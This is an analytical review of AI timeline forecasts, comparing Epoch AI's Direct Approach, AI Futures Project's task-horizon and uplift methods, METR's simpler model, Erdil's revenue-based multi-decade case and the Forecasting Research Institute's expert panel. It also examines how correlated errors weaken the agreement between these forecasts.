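Keeping an ideal reader guessing over ten times as much text takes about 3 million times as much compute. Epoch AI's 80% interval for the length of the text runs from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, which by this formula spans 13 orders of magnitude in compute. Human readers are slower than ideal ones. Epoch AI's guess is a factor of 53, with a 15th percentile of 10 and an 85th of 290, and that range alone changes the compute requirement by more than nine orders of magnitude.

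Both guesses come from polls of Epoch AI's staff, and Epoch AI calls its parameter estimates "illustrative and highly speculative". The scaling law comes from models trained on internet text rather than on scientific work. The main objection to the method is that its precise-looking mathematics enormously magnifies any errors in these guesses.

Epoch AI treats the result as a soft upper bound, because developers may find a way to get good reasoning that takes less compute than imitating human text. It therefore reduces each requirement's distance from 10^25 FLOP, measured in orders of magnitude, to 5/7 of its original size, so 10^32 becomes 10^30. The choice of 5/7 is another judgement.

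*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that the Direct Approach model's median date for transformative AI is 2029, compared with 2036 under an earlier set of defaults. The later version gives a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and only 85% by 2050. In the model, compute growth slows as spending approaches a limited share of world output, so if transformative AI requires more compute than the period of fast growth supplies, it arrives decades later. Epoch AI presents these figures as the output of an extrapolation, not as its staff's overall view.

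### Required task horizons

AI Futures Project has mostly set its requirement as a task horizon. Its target is the *automated coder*, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo cut the 80% task horizon he thinks this requires from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

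The lower requirement explains only part of the shift. At Kokotajlo's new doubling time of four months, a threefold cut saves about six months. The rest came from other changes, including shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months. If the 80% record, about 1.5 hours in April 2026, kept doubling every four months, it would not reach a working year until autumn 2029. His median is earlier than that, so it also relies on growth becoming steeper.

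When a forecaster lowers the required task horizon because a new model seems impressive, the change is hard to check. Kokotajlo may have learned something about how useful a given task horizon is, but nobody has measured which horizon makes engineers dispensable. By August 2026, AI Futures Project itself listed this gap among the method's "huge weaknesses" and doubted whether any finite task horizon would correspond to an automated coder.

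*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a Redwood Research post, forecasts that by the end of 2026 AI will reach a 50% task horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Yet it puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly under 30%. On that view, a one-year horizon on such tasks is little evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

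The curve's shape adds more uncertainty. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that one parameter in AI Futures Project's model, which determines whether each doubling gets easier, can move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Thomas Kwa of METR built an alternative with eight parameters instead of 33 and no task horizon. It treats the share of AI research tasks that AI can do as a logistic function of effective compute:

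f = σ(v × (log(effective compute) − log E))

Here E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v determines how quickly the share rises. Kwa estimated the share at 25% to 50% in January 2026 and expected it to exceed 99% around 2032.

This replaces the required task horizon with a guess about v. To go from half the tasks to 99%, effective compute has to grow by a factor of 99^(1/v). Kwa's range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2, so the growth needed is between about 1,000-fold and 240 million-fold. At the model's initial growth rate of 13x a year, that takes between 2.7 and 7.5 years. The range is wide, but repeated studies of how much AI speeds up researchers could narrow it, so it is better for the forecast to depend on an uncertain v than on a task horizon that nobody can link to a job.

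### Abilities that have no trend yet

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reject using trend lines to predict when AI will reach a particular capability. In *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, they accept that a line that has been straight for many years often continues for another year or two. But they argue that nobody could have said in advance how well a model with a given perplexity (a measure of how well it predicts text) would play chess, and that nobody knows, likewise, where on the line AI will gain the ability to kill everyone. In their view, developers can only find out by running the AI.

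A forecaster can reply that, at growth of 13.5x a year, uncertainty about the requirement by a factor of a million spans only 5.3 years. This reply depends on the ability appearing within that range, so it fails if the ability needs something that more compute doesn't supply or if growth slows first. The objection also doesn't support late dates, since an unknown threshold may be just ahead. It is strongest against the claim that the next tenfold increase is safe because the dangerous level is far away.

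In its 2030 report, Epoch AI acknowledges that nobody knows how much more scaling general intelligence needs, whether it also needs new algorithms, or whether those would arrive by 2030. Even the known gaps in AI's abilities were hard to count, because poor use of long documents and unreliable reasoning might be one problem or two. Epoch AI therefore forecasts, as a minimum, that AI will keep improving at tasks where it already improves with scale. Such a forecast can be right about every benchmark without giving a date for human-level AI.

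Erdil thinks such a minimum is likely to be far too low over a decade. He points to a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could do, which doesn't include question answering, image generation, programming or mathematics. He argues that economists who described AI in the 2010s as cheap prediction made a similar mistake, as did Daron Acemoglu when he estimated in 2024 that AI would raise output by only 0.7% in ten years. Erdil would extrapolate trends for tasks that AI can already do at some basic level. For other tasks, he would reason from the compute and data that people need to do them.

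That advice is more useful for widening a forecast's range than for choosing a date. In 1999, Ray Kurzweil used the brain's computing power to predict human-level AI in 2029, while Cotra's brain-based median was 2050. Reasoning from the brain can show that an ability is physically possible long before it shows up on any benchmark, but the predicted year still depends on which compute requirement the forecaster chooses.

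### Erdil's case for multi-decade timelines

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gives a median of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work, and a 30% chance that it can within ten. He asks people with shorter timelines which trend they are projecting. No benchmark measures the automation of remote work, and extrapolating labour's share of the US economy would give a date a century or more away. AI may seem to be getting more impressive, but no one knows how impressive it must become before remote workers are unnecessary.

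He prefers Nvidia's revenue because it covers most buyers of AI chips and is reported quarterly. To set the target, he starts from the $7.4 trillion a year that Americans earn in jobs they could do from home. He multiplies this by four to cover the whole world, which gives about $30 trillion, then lowers it to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs.

The date then depends on how revenue grows. If growth stays exponential, revenue reaches the target in seven to eight years. But since early 2023 annualised revenue had risen steadily by $20 billion a quarter, and at that pace reaching $20 trillion would take about 250 years. Erdil considers the linear projection much too pessimistic and chooses one between the two, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. Seven doublings would take revenue from $160 billion to about $20 trillion. If the first takes a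 year and each later one takes 1/0.7 times as long as the one before, all seven take 26 years, compared with seven years at a constant growth rate.

His precedent is the internet. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, but has since doubled at most twice more after adjusting for inflation. One industry is a small sample, but it shows that fast revenue growth can stop well short of its apparent potential.

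Erdil also doubts that AI research can automate itself early and cause a sudden acceleration. He argues that research is as messy as other office work and needs experimental compute and data as well as ideas. He calls these arguments "not very strong" and gives about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress speeds up tenfold within the decade with little growth in compute. Kwa's model tests part of this disagreement. It includes compute as an input to research and excludes full automation, yet reaches 99% automation in about 2032. But it starts from today's automated share, so its forecast will be too early if the remaining tasks are much harder than those already automated, as Erdil expects.

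Erdil also argues from the compute needed to run AI workers, who he expects will at first need at least as much as the brains they replace. All human brains together perform about 10^25 FLOP a second, compared with 4 × 10^21 for Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024. He calculates that in 20 years, spending of $10 trillion a year would buy ten times the brains' total. However, if the stock of chips kept growing 2.3x a year, the rate in Epoch AI's 2030 report, it would match the brains in 2034. His 20-year figure therefore depends on a slowdown here too.

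So far, one part of the evidence has gone against Erdil. AI Futures Project notes that Anthropic's annualised revenue kept growing tenfold a year after passing $10 billion. This evidence is limited because one company can grow by taking customers from others, while Erdil's trend covers the industry. He is also forecasting a later milestone than an automated coder. Companies could replace their programmers years before the world's accountants and lawyers lose their jobs, so some of the gap between his date and AI Futures Project's exists because they are forecasting different things.

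### When several trends give one date

In August 2026, AI Futures Project added two ways to set the requirement for an automated coder. In the first, it fits the leading developer's revenue to AI capability, then guesses how much revenue an automated coder would bring. This method comes closest to answering Erdil, since it also projects money, but it assumes growth of 5x to 7x a year. The second uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2x, assumes the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and sets the target at 20x. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

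In this calculation, the target matters less than the starting value. A target of 32x adds only three or four months, whereas starting from 1.04x, Kokotajlo's lower bound for present uplift, would take 44 months instead of 21. Some readers also dispute the target. One commenter on AI Futures Project's update objected that speeding up human coders is no evidence that AI can work without them. An author replied that AI is taking over the work gradually, so uplift is a valid proxy for how much is left.

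All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took their agreement as a reason for somewhat more confidence, since he had guessed the inputs without calculating the results. How much more depends on whether the methods' errors are related. If three forecasts have equally large errors with a correlation of ρ, the error of their average is

single error × √((1 + 2ρ)/3)

With unrelated errors, averaging cuts the error by 42%. With a correlation of 0.8, it cuts it by only 7%.

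The correlation here is probably high, because each method estimates the same quantity, the effective compute needed for an automated coder, and one model then projects when developers will reach it. If compute grows more slowly than the model assumes, all three dates will be too early. Their agreement is therefore some evidence about the compute requirement, but almost none about compute growth. Even the estimates of the requirement are not fully independent, because the same forecasters chose all the inputs. AI Futures Project admits that they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views, and that Lifland saw results from the simpler uplift model before setting his inputs for that method. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten similarly suspects that if Cotra had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she might have adjusted something else to keep a reasonable-sounding date.

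Wider comparisons have the same problem. Sarma and colleagues treat surveys, prediction markets and compute models as independent methods, so they count the shared shift towards earlier dates as stronger evidence. But experts and traders read the compute models and watch the same products improve. The compute models also overlap, since Tom Davidson's model and Epoch AI's later GATE model both took their training requirement from the biological anchors method. It would be more informative if a compute forecast agreed with evidence that doesn't depend on compute growth, such as repeated trials inside companies of how much work AI can take over.

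### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a strong record in earlier forecasting contests) and members of the public, conducted in April and May 2026. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

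The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median year is 2047. Without that assumption, the dates are later. Multiplying the experts' probabilities by 80% gives a 20% chance by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050, and the overall chance passes 50% only in the late 2050s.

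| Forecast | Target | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Human-level AI | 2050 |
| Epoch AI's Direct Approach | Transformative AI | 2029 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 |
| Lifland, early 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2030 |
| METR's simpler model | 99% of AI research tasks | about 2032 |
| Erdil | All remote work | about 2045 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AGI, if before 2100 | 2050 |

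The definition explains only part of the gap between the panel and the trend-based forecasts. AI Futures Project also forecasts an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a higher standard of skill than the panel's. According to a reader's question about the August update, Kokotajlo's median for such an AI is November 2028. Unlike the panel's forecasts, his assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, but two decades is a large gap for politics and cost to explain. The panel evidently expects the trends to slow, or to matter less than he thinks.

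The survey's short-run record suggests that its experts expect too much slowing. The median expert predicted that the best 80% task horizon at the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same experts gave even odds of reaching eight hours by 2030. If the horizon took from May until the end of 2030 to grow to eight hours, its doubling time would be about six times as long as the one METR measured for 2019–2025.

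The forecasts in an earlier survey were further off. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports a median forecast that AI would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that other models had already solved three between them. With so few problems, a model with a true success rate as low as 15% or as high as 55% could plausibly get the same score.

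The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds the same pattern in 38 questions put to 169 people in 2022 and resolved by mid-2025, with experts and superforecasters both underestimating AI progress. But in the survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecasts were about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more. They were 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity benchmark, apparently partly because some participants had not extrapolated its existing trend.

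These misses are a good reason to distrust the panel's forecasts of benchmark scores but a weaker reason to change its date for AGI, because an expert can underestimate benchmark scores and still be right that benchmarks leave out much of what professionals do. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews forecasts from five groups of experts and finds that every group has shortened its estimates in recent years and that none seems especially reliable.
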